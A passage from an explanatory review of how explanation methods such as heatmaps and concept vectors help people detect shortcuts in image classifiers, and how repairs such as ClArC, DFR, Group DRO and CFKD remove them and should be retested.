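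The experiments tested integrated gradients, one method that finds influential training images, and another that extracts concepts. The two shape datasets were dSprites, with simple flat shapes, and 3dshapes, with objects in coloured rooms. The column "Heatmap, cue absent" covers images with neither the planted cue nor the label it predicted.

| Collection and cue | Heatmap, all images | Heatmap, cue absent | Influential images | Concepts |
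|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6% | 99.7% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7% | 98.4% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

On 3dshapes, the classifier almost always identified a flawed network from its heatmap, even when the image did not contain the cue. These heatmaps therefore contained information about the flaw, but Cardozo and colleagues say that people would see nothing obviously wrong with them.

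This result contradicts the earlier experiment less than the paper's subtitle suggests (*Some Post-Hoc Explanations May be Effective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlations*). The classifier had learned from 70 networks with the same shortcut it later had to detect. A hospital with one X-ray model and an unknown shortcut has no such examples. It could train its own flawed models with various planted cues, but a classifier that learned from models relying on stripes might not recognise one that relies on a tag.

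The classifier may itself have used a shortcut. The flawed networks were trained on altered images, which could have changed their heatmaps in ways that have little to do with relying on the cue. Training would have rewarded the classifier for detecting any such difference.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. They constructed ideal heatmaps that showed exactly what a model relied on, and compared them with pure noise. The known-shortcut measure gave 1.000 for the ideal heatmaps and 0.965 for the noise, while the unknown-shortcut measure gave 0.991 and 0.996. The trained classifier separated the two much more clearly, with scores of 82% and 51%. But the weakness may be less severe on real images, because Adebayo and colleagues found that unrelated natural pictures had a similarity below 0.005.

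### Whether people learn how the model decides

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested people instead of a classifier in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They reasoned that if an explanation helps someone understand a model, that person should get better at predicting the model's answers to new images. They reused the 2016 husky-and-wolf problem and trained a network on pictures whose backgrounds predicted the label.

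In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the network's answers and then predicted its answers to seven new ones. Some participants also saw heatmaps with the first five images, but nobody saw heatmaps while predicting. Another group saw maps of eye-catching regions, unrelated to the network, to check whether any coloured map would help by holding people's attention. The network was wrong about half of the images, so recognising the animal didn't help participants predict the network's answer.

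Colin and colleagues also tested two other tasks. In one, a network separated two plant families by their leaves, which most people can't do. In the other, an ImageNet network confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows how often participants predicted the network's answer in the last of the three tests:

| Map shown with the training images | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
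| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Unrelated to the network | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Plain gradient | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2% | 85.3% | 58.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| Covering parts of the image | 78.1% | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 67.9% | 79.5% | 62.6% |

Grad-CAM raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on the husky task, which had 242 participants. SmoothGrad and covering parts of the image also significantly improved accuracy across all three tests. This study provides better evidence than the 2016 study because different people saw each kind of map. It also shows that people can use heatmaps to discover a shortcut they didn't know about.

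But the task favoured heatmaps. The shortcut was the background, which is large and in every picture, so participants didn't have to find the few images that contained it. They also had only two labels to consider. In Adebayo and colleagues' test of an unknown tag, by contrast, the images did not contain the tag.

The fox test is the closest to an investigator's work, because its aim was to understand the errors of a network that nobody had deliberately biased. None of the heatmap methods helped. Colin and colleagues think this is because heatmaps show which parts of an image the network used but not what it detected there. Both kinds of fox have ears and a snout, so knowing that the network used the ears helps little without also knowing which ear shape it associates with each kind.

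To test this idea, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The more similar the regions, the less the heatmaps helped people. In the fox task, every method highlighted regions that looked very alike. This supports their explanation, but the fox task also differs from the others in other ways.

A common measure of faithfulness did not predict which methods would help participants. It removes the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest and records how far the model's score falls. Some of the methods that did best on this measure were the least useful. The apparent trade-off between faithfulness and usefulness is uncertain because each task included only six methods, but a developer can't assume that people will best understand the method with the highest faithfulness score.

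Other kinds of explanation do not necessarily solve the problem. Colin and colleagues cite a study that built an artificial dataset, so the researchers knew which features biased the classifier. People identified those features no better with counterfactual images or concept-based explanations than with no explanation.

### How practitioners look for faults

Practitioners normally choose which images and explanations to examine, and they can change their minds as they go. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) watched 18 machine-learning practitioners do this for an hour each. The participants had to decide whether a model that recognised ten bird species was ready for use. They could consult heatmaps, lists of features the model used across a whole species, and a table showing which species it confused.

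The researchers had planted several faults. Every training picture of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus, but some test pictures did not, so relying on the cactus caused visible errors. The model also recognised hooded mergansers by the water around them. The test pictures contained water too, so this shortcut produced correct answers.

Participants in a study by Balayn and colleagues found an average of 3.5 faults with a suitable correction for each, and experienced participants found up to seven. A well-described fault without a correction counted as half. The average is encouraging, but no comparison group searched without explanations, and the researchers later drew participants' attention to four specific failures, so the study does not show how many faults the explanations alone would have revealed.

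Shortcuts like the one for mergansers were easy to miss. Participants usually began with species the model often got wrong, and did not think to look for bad reasons behind right answers unless the researchers prompted them. Some found such shortcuts by accident while comparing heatmaps of wrong and right answers. Others browsed the list of features for a species and noticed words that had little to do with birds, such as "water" or "branch".

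This second route is promising for finding unknown shortcuts because nobody has to suspect water beforehand. It still requires a method that can describe the model's features in words, and someone who knows the task well enough to recognize an unexpected one.

Participants also reached wrong conclusions. Some assumed that any feature the model used for a right answer must be a good one, and then blamed wrong answers on whatever the heatmap showed. Others formed a theory from a few pictures and did not check it against more. One participant decided that the model relied too much on colour, found pictures that seemed to support this, and stopped looking for other faults.

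Participants found it especially difficult to explain one rare error, in which the model mistook a lesser goldfinch for a hairy woodpecker. Only two experienced participants suggested plausible causes. Others said they needed more examples of the same failure to compare.

### Whether people reject a flawed model

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training images or only the model's predictions.

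The table gives the median rating, which is the middle one when all the ratings are put in order:

| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Flawed model, not warned | Flawed model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues are right that unwarned participants did not conclusively reject the flawed model with any of the methods. All three explanations lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, and the researchers marked these results as statistically significant. The explanations may have made people more doubtful without persuading them to keep the model out of use.

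Doubt is useful only if people doubt flawed models more than normal ones. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, unwarned participants rated the flawed model one point lower than the normal model. With influential images, they gave both models a 3, which suggests they were cautious in general rather than able to tell the models apart.

A one-point difference between medians is too small to show that an explanation worked. Warned participants who saw no explanation gave the flawed model a median of 4 and the normal model a 3, a one-point difference in the wrong direction. For the flawed model, the SmoothGrad group's median was one point below the control group's whether or not participants had been warned, but the difference was significant only for unwarned participants.

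Medians also don't show how opinions were divided. Ratings of 1, 1, 3, 4 and 4 have the same median as five ratings of 3, but the first group contains two people who would definitely not use the model. Those two might be enough to keep a company from using the model if it investigates every serious objection, but they might make no difference if it follows the majority.

Only the warned participants with TCAV scores gave the flawed model a 2. This fits the earlier results, because TCAV can score a suspected visible cue directly. They gave the normal model a 3, still only one point higher, but their rating of the flawed model was on the negative side of the scale.

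The ratings do not show whether an unwarned participant who chose 3 had noticed the shortcut. That person may have seen the cue but thought it unimportant, or may have found the explanation confusing. Participants also gave reasons for their ratings, and counting how many named the planted cue would help separate noticing it from deciding on a rating.

### Clinicians who follow a biased model

Doctors usually decide about a patient, not about whether to deploy a model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised study of this situation, in which Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding, Jenna Wiens and colleagues tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was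 pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

Each clinician was to see two cases without a model, three with an ordinary model and three with a deliberately biased one. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps. Without a model, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%.

| Model and explanation | Change in accuracy, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
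|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no heatmap | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Ordinary model with heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, no heatmap | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy much more than the ordinary model raised it. Out of 100 diagnoses, a clinician would get about 73 right alone, 62 with a biased model, and 64 with a biased model and its heatmap. The heatmap improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The study therefore doesn't rule out an effect from heatmaps, but even a 7.2-point improvement would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without the model.

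The shortcut did appear in these heatmaps. For the model biased by age, they highlighted signs irrelevant to pneumonia, such as low bone density, which is common in older patients. To use this information, a clinician had to recognise what the highlighted area showed, realise that it was irrelevant, and give less weight to the model's answer. Each clinician also saw only three biased cases, which gave them little opportunity to notice a pattern across patients.

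A smaller experiment suggests that heatmaps may add little even when the model is helpful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the model's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. The additional increase with heatmaps was not statistically significant. The study did not test a shortcut, so it is only indirect evidence about whether heatmaps protect people from one.

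The review also describes an experiment with 118 people who were not medical experts. Participants who saw counterfactual images reported better understanding, more trust and greater satisfaction than those who saw LIME or LRP heatmaps. But if the model relies on a shortcut, a convincing explanation could make people more likely to follow its errors.

Jabbour and colleagues' accuracy figures do not show why clinicians followed the biased models. Some may not have recognised the highlighted bone, while others may have recognised it but still trusted the prediction. A future trial could tell these apart by asking clinicians, before they give a diagnosis, what the model relied on. If most could not answer, they would need clearer explanations or training in reading them. If most identified the irrelevant cue but followed the model anyway, a clearer heatmap would be unlikely to help. The hospital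 might then do better to withhold any prediction that a check finds to depend on such a cue.

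## Repairing the model to confirm the diagnosis

Repairing a model can test a diagnosis as well as improve the model. Suppose an investigator concludes that an X-ray model labelled a healthy patient "sick" because of the hospital tag. If that is right, removing the model's reliance on the tag should correct the error. It should also correct the errors on other patients whose tags suggest the wrong label, so worst-group accuracy should rise.

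A lower score on the failed image is not enough. Say the model's "sick" score for this patient is 0.95 with the tag and 0.05 after someone edits the tag out. If a repair changes these scores to 0.55 and 0.45, the model has only become less confident, and the tag still decides the label. If the scores become 0.30 and 0.28, the tag hardly matters any more. The investigator should therefore check two things after a repair:

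| Does the tag still change the answer? | Does the failure remain? | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The removal was incomplete, so the diagnosis is still untested |
| No | Yes | The diagnosis was wrong, there is a second shortcut, or the network never learned to recognise the disease |
| No | No | The result supports the diagnosis |
| Yes | No | Something else corrected the failure, such as a different threshold or more training data |

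*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) describes a network that was trained to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four planted shortcuts and had not learned the intended feature. Retraining only its last layer on images with altered shortcuts gave a worst-group accuracy of 19%, while retraining the whole network gave 71%. The original network had relied so heavily on the shortcuts that its earlier layers contained little useful information about the animals.

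Even when the failure disappears, the investigator needs a control, because retraining can help for unrelated reasons. Bender and colleagues found that their repair method improved models even when the planted cue had no link to the label, perhaps because it also reduced reliance on cues they didn't know about. An investigator could apply the same repair to an irrelevant mark, such as a scratch on the film. If that also corrects the error, then the success of the original repair is little evidence that the tag caused it.

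### Penalising the wrong region

Right for the Right Reasons, a method from 2017, retrains a model with a penalty for using parts of the image that a person has marked as irrelevant. In general form, it minimises

ordinary loss + λ Σ_i m_i r_i²

Here r_i is the heatmap score of pixel i, usually a gradient. The mask m_i is 1 for irrelevant pixels and 0 elsewhere, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the X-ray model, a person would mark the corner that contains the tag.

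The penalty has the same weaknesses as the heatmap. In the earlier two-input model with a capped score, both gradients were 0 when the lungs and the tag each indicated disease. The penalty would then also be 0, even though the tag alone was enough for the maximum score.

A mask also can't separate a shortcut from an intended feature when both are in the same part of the image. Bender and colleagues studied microscope images of follicles, the structures in an ovary that contain egg cells. The task is to tell growing follicles from dormant ones by their layers of cells, but growing follicles also tend to be larger, so a network can use size as a shortcut. Masking the follicle to remove the size cue would hide the cell layers too.

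### Projecting out a concept vector

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) is a family of repairs that use a concept vector for the shortcut. The projective version, P-ClArC, inserts a step into the network that gives every image the same amount of the shortcut. If a is an image's activations in one layer and v is the concept vector, scaled to length 1, the new activations are

h(a) = a − [v · (a − z)] v

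where z is the average activation of images without the shortcut.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations a₁ and a₂, and the tag's concept vector is v = (0.6, 0.8). Adding a tag changes the activations by (3, 4), and disease changes them by (4, −3), which is at right angles to v. Healthy patients without a tag have activations of (0, 0), which we use as z. The network labels a patient "sick" if 0.76a₁ + 0.68a₂ − 2 is above 0.

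| Patient | Activations before | Score before | Activations after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, no tag | (0, 0) | −2, "healthy" | (0, 0) | −2, "healthy" |
| Healthy, with tag | (3, 4) | 3, "sick" | (0, 0) | −2, "healthy" |
| Sick, no tag | (4, −3) | −1, "healthy" | (4, −3) | −1, "healthy" |
| Sick, with tag | (7, 1) | 4, "sick" | (4, −3) | −1, "healthy" |

The repaired model misses every sick patient, but an investigator who replayed only the misdiagnosed healthy patient would call the repair a success. The projection removed the tag's influence without making the model rely enough on the lungs. The disease still raises the score from −2 to −1, so retraining the last layer can correct the model, for example by changing the constant from −2 to −0.5. Sick patients then score 0.5 and healthy ones −0.5. Delzer and Bender warn that the layers before the projection must stay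 fixed during this retraining. Otherwise the network may learn to represent the tag in a new direction that the projection doesn't remove.

In this example, the projection keeps the whole disease signal because disease and tag point in perpendicular directions. If disease instead changed the activations by (5, 0), the projection would turn this into (3.2, −2.4), which has length 4 instead of 5, so a fifth of the disease signal would be lost. If disease and tag pointed in the same direction, the projection would remove the disease signal entirely.

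Augmentative ClArC does the opposite and adds the shortcut to every image, by taking z from images that contain it. Because the unrepaired model would then label all of them "sick", this version always needs retraining. Right Reason ClArC, or RR-ClArC, leaves the activations alone and retrains the network to ignore the concept vector. It minimises

ordinary loss + λ (∇_a[m · f(a)] · v)²

where f(a) contains the scores for all classes and m selects which of them to correct. The term in brackets is the sensitivity that TCAV measures, so the penalty is smallest when a small change along v has no effect on the selected scores. In the example, the network's sensitivity to the tag is 0.76 × 0.6 + 0.68 × 0.8 = 1. Weights of (0.16, −0.12) would reduce it to 0 and keep the response to disease.

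### Giving rare groups more weight

Some repairs need no explanation of the model, only a record of which images contain the shortcut. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) assumes that the network already recognises the disease but gives the tag too much weight. It keeps the earlier layers and retrains the last one on a set with equally many images from each group. If m is the number of images per group and there are four groups, it minimises

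(1/4) Σ_g (1/m) Σ_{i in g} L(w · φ(x_i) + b, y_i)

where φ(x_i) is the fixed representation of image i, y_i is its label, and w and b belong to the last layer. In the hospital example, the smallest groups have 25 patients, so the balanced set contains only 100 of the 1,000 images.

Group Distributionally Robust Optimization (Group DRO) uses all the images and can change every layer. It minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

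max_g [ ℓ_g(θ) + C / √n_g ]

Here ℓ_g is the average loss on group g, n_g is its size, and C sets how strongly the extra term favours small groups. With C = 1, the extra term is 0.2 for a group of 25 patients and about 0.05 for a group of 475. In practice, the algorithm trains on all groups at once and gradually gives more weight to those with high losses. It also needs strong limits on the size of the network's weights, to keep the network from memorising the rare patients.

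### Adding counterfactual images

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) creates new examples for the rare groups. Bender and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Edit each training image until the model changes its answer.
2. Ask a teacher, such as a radiologist, whether the correct label has changed too.
3. If it hasn't, add the edited image to the training data with its original label.
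4. Retrain the model, and repeat if necessary.

If the generator adds a tag to a healthy patient's X-ray and the model changes its answer to "sick", the radiologist would say that the patient still looks healthy. The edited X-ray then becomes a new training example of a healthy patient with a tag. Nobody has to know about the tag beforehand, and the method can work even if the original data contain no such patients. By contrast, DFR, Group DRO and the ClArC repairs all need some examples that separate the shortcut from the label.

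Feedback accuracy is the share of edits that the teacher accepts as real changes of class. It should rise as the model stops relying on the shortcut, because an edit must then change the signs of disease to change the model's answer.

In a test with simple squares, feedback improved the classifier whether it came from a person, a mask marking the relevant region or another model. With random feedback, the classifier did no better than guessing, so the improvement depended on the content of the feedback and not just on having more images. CFKD also depends heavily on its image generator. On tissue images from two hospitals, it raised accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7% with its usual generator, but three other generators left accuracy unchanged or lowered it.

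### The 2026 comparison

Delzer and Bender compared five repairs when examples that contradict the shortcut are very rare. They used these tasks:

| Task | Intended feature | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling | Facial expression | Opacity of a watermark |
| Blond | Hair colour | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Cancer in a tissue sample | Colours typical of one hospital |
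| Follicles | Layers of cells | Size of the follicle |

Each of the first four tasks had two collections of 1,000 images. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of images of both classes. In the asymmetric version, the shortcut was almost absent from one class and present in half the images of the other. Each rare group had eight training images and two validation images. The follicle collection had 1,507 images and a natural shortcut, with at least 93 training images in every group.

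The table shows average group accuracy, which is the mean of the accuracies on the four groups. The repairs that need group labels used the true labels. The two rows of averages are calculated from the published results.

| Collection | No repair | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
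| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
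| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| Average of the nine | 64.7% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 75.2% | 71.3% | 68.8% |
| Average worst-group accuracy | 22.3% | 63.4% | 60.5% | 47.9% | 48.4% | 35.8% |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine collections. Its lead was smaller on worst-group accuracy, where it came first on four collections and RR-ClArC on three. On the asymmetric Camelyon17 images, CFKD did not raise average group accuracy, and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find out why, partly because they lacked the expertise to judge whether the edited tissue looked realistic.

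Sidney Bender developed CFKD and is second author on the comparison, and Ole Delzer co-wrote the 2025 paper about CFKD. Many results in the two papers are identical, so the comparison isn't independent confirmation. CFKD's teacher was a model trained on balanced data without the shortcut, which a real investigator would not have. A human expert could replace the teacher but might make more mistakes over thousands of images.

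DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse images from the original training. In most cases, the network already classified all 32 of them correctly, which left almost nothing to fix. With more data, the ranking of the methods can change. On the much larger Waterbirds benchmark, Alavi measured a worst-group accuracy of 74.1% without a repair, 86.3% with Group DRO and 92.2% with DFR.

On the symmetric squares, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 1.8% to 50.3% but made the model less confident and less accurate on the common groups. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC improved the rare groups without this decline.

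### Imperfect labels and unreliable choices

In practice, nobody may have recorded which images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy, which groups images by their heatmaps. It gave usable labels for only five of the nine collections. These are the average group accuracies over those five, again calculated from the published results:

| Repair | True labels | SpRAy labels |
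|---|---|---|
| DFR | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 79.1% | 75.8% |

The averages, which show modest losses, leave out the four collections where SpRAy failed. They also hide the follicle result, where wrong labels led RR-ClArC to lower average group accuracy from 72.5% to 68.8%. In one watermark collection, SpRAy assigned 30 images to a rare group with ten true members, and only six of the 30 belonged there.

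Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so the researchers drew most of the groups by hand on a plot of the heatmaps. They doubt that someone unaware of the shortcut could have found the same groups. For some collections, SpRAy instead separated images by a black bar or by background colour, which may have been further, unplanned shortcuts.

The other major difficulty was choosing between versions of a repaired model. With two validation images in a rare group, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that guesses on two such groups has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four images right. If an investigator tests 20 such models that guess independently, there is about a 72% chance that at least one will look perfect.

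This affected the results. On the asymmetric hair-colour images, P-ClArC did better on the validation data when applied near the start of the network, but better on the test data when applied at a middle layer. Changing only the method of fitting the concept vector would have raised P-ClArC's score on the follicles from 76.6% to 81.1%. When RR-ClArC used SpRAy labels on the follicles, choosing a version by validation accuracy worked about as well as choosing one at random. A failed repair may therefore mean only that the investigator picked a poor version of it.

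### Removing the shortcut from the data

Repairing a network does nothing for the next one that somebody trains on the same images. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, remove the shortcut from the training images instead. Their method, DictXAI, describes each image x as a combination of a few patterns d_j from a dictionary, such as short strokes. It chooses the strengths α_j that minimise

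½ ‖Σ_j α_j d_j − x‖² + λ Σ_j |α_j|

The penalty sets most strengths to zero. DictXAI then calculates how much each pattern contributed to the prediction. If some of the patterns form the shortcut, the software subtracts them from the images, and a new model is trained on the edited images.

The researchers tested this on handwritten digits, adding a stripe, a dotted line or a small signature to every training image of a 6. They measured the retrained models' accuracy on digits where the mark was equally common in all classes. Removing 1.0% to 5.8% of the dictionary's patterns brought accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points of a model trained on clean images. Removing individual pixels or other kinds of pattern worked less well, often because it damaged the digit or left visible traces.

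This test was easier than a real investigation. The software used a mask that showed exactly where the mark was. The researchers also tried many removal levels and reported the one with the best test accuracy, which an investigator who didn't know the shortcut could not do. Finally, a stripe on a digit is much easier to subtract than a difference in contrast between two scanners.

Unlike repairing the failed network, retraining on cleaned data produces a new model. It shows whether the marks in the data led new models to make the error, but the network from the incident may still have failed for another reason.

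### When removing one shortcut exposes another

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, a 2023 paper by Li and colleagues, described cases in which reducing reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on another. Alavi offers an explanation using a simplified linear model in which each cue has a strength. An image's score is the strength of the intended feature, plus the strengths of all shortcuts that agree with the correct label, minus the strengths of those that contradict it. The model labels the image correctly if this score is above 0. A successful repair removes one shortcut from the sum.

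Suppose the lungs have strength 2, the tag 1.5 and the contrast of the image 2.5:

| Patients | No repair | Tag removed | Contrast removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag and contrast both agree with the label | 6 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Only the tag contradicts it | 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Only the contrast contradicts it | 1 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Both contradict it | −2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

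Removing the tag makes the model wrong about patients for whom only the contrast is misleading, because the tag had helped the lungs outweigh the contrast. The worst group improves from −2 to −0.5, but the model still gets it wrong. Removing the contrast instead corrects every group, even though the model still uses the tag. In this theory, it's best to remove the strongest shortcut first.

Alavi found the predicted pattern in photographs of birds where both the background and a watermark were shortcuts:

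| Shortcut removed | Only the background contradicts the label | Only the watermark contradicts the label | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | not given | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | not given | 85.8% |
| Both | not given | not given | 98.2% |

In a larger test, the images had eight planted shortcuts and the repair removed four. Accuracy fell by 42 percentage points on images where some, but not all, of the remaining four contradicted the label. These results fit the theory, but they come from one researcher and nobody else has repeated them yet. The researcher used AI tools to draft the proofs and run the experiments, and says they reviewed all of that work.

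A simple test can also miss a second shortcut. When there were eight shortcuts, changing one rarely changed the label because the others outweighed it. A search for changed labels found no shortcuts in three of five training runs, while a search for changed scores found all eight. An investigator who removes the tag and sees the same label should therefore compare the scores.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) criticises evaluations of repairs for mainly checking whether a model avoids particular known shortcuts. Passing such a check does not show that the model now uses the intended feature.

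### What a retest should contain

A retest after an incident should start by replaying the recorded input. The old model has to fail on it again, and the repaired model has to run on it with the same preprocessing and settings. The incident image should not be used in the repair, because the network could then have memorised the right answer.

The next part uses altered versions of the incident. For the X-ray, these would include the image without the tag, with the tag in another corner, and with an irrelevant mark of the same size. If the investigator suspects several shortcuts, the retest should cover every combination of them. Alavi recommends reporting the accuracy for each combination, because accuracy for the worst group can improve while accuracy for another group falls.

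Someone must also check that the edits did not change the correct answer. In the bird experiment, Alavi swapped the bird in 5% of the training edits but kept the old label. When the repair covered only the background, these mislabeled edits lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Edits can also fail to change the background. In tests with automatically generated edits, only 14% to 43% of the edits that the software accepted had changed it.

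Alavi also gives a formula for how much the edits could raise the model's error rate. Leaving out the margins for sampling error, it is

error on edited images ≤ ordinary error + c / (1 − δ)

where c is the share of accepted edits that change the model's answer and δ is the share of accepted edits that are faulty. If the ordinary error is 5%, edits change 3% of the answers and 10% of the edits are faulty, the limit is about 8.3%. The formula assumes that the valid edits come from a representative selection of images. It covers only the kinds of edit tested, one at a time, so it gives no protection against an unknown shortcut.

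The retest therefore also needs new, unedited images in which the shortcut is absent or no longer predicts the label, such as X-rays from a hospital that uses no tags. They should include both sick and healthy patients, because the repair in the projection example corrected the errors on healthy patients by making the model miss every sick one. As with replays, if the model makes no mistakes on 59 images from a group, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on that group is below 5%. One shortcut and two labels make four groups, so the test needs 236 images. With three shortcuts, there are 16 groups and it needs 944.

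A successful repair may lower accuracy on the original hospital's images, because the model no longer uses a cue that usually predicted the correct label at that hospital. A developer who requires the repaired model to match the old average accuracy may therefore reject a good repair.
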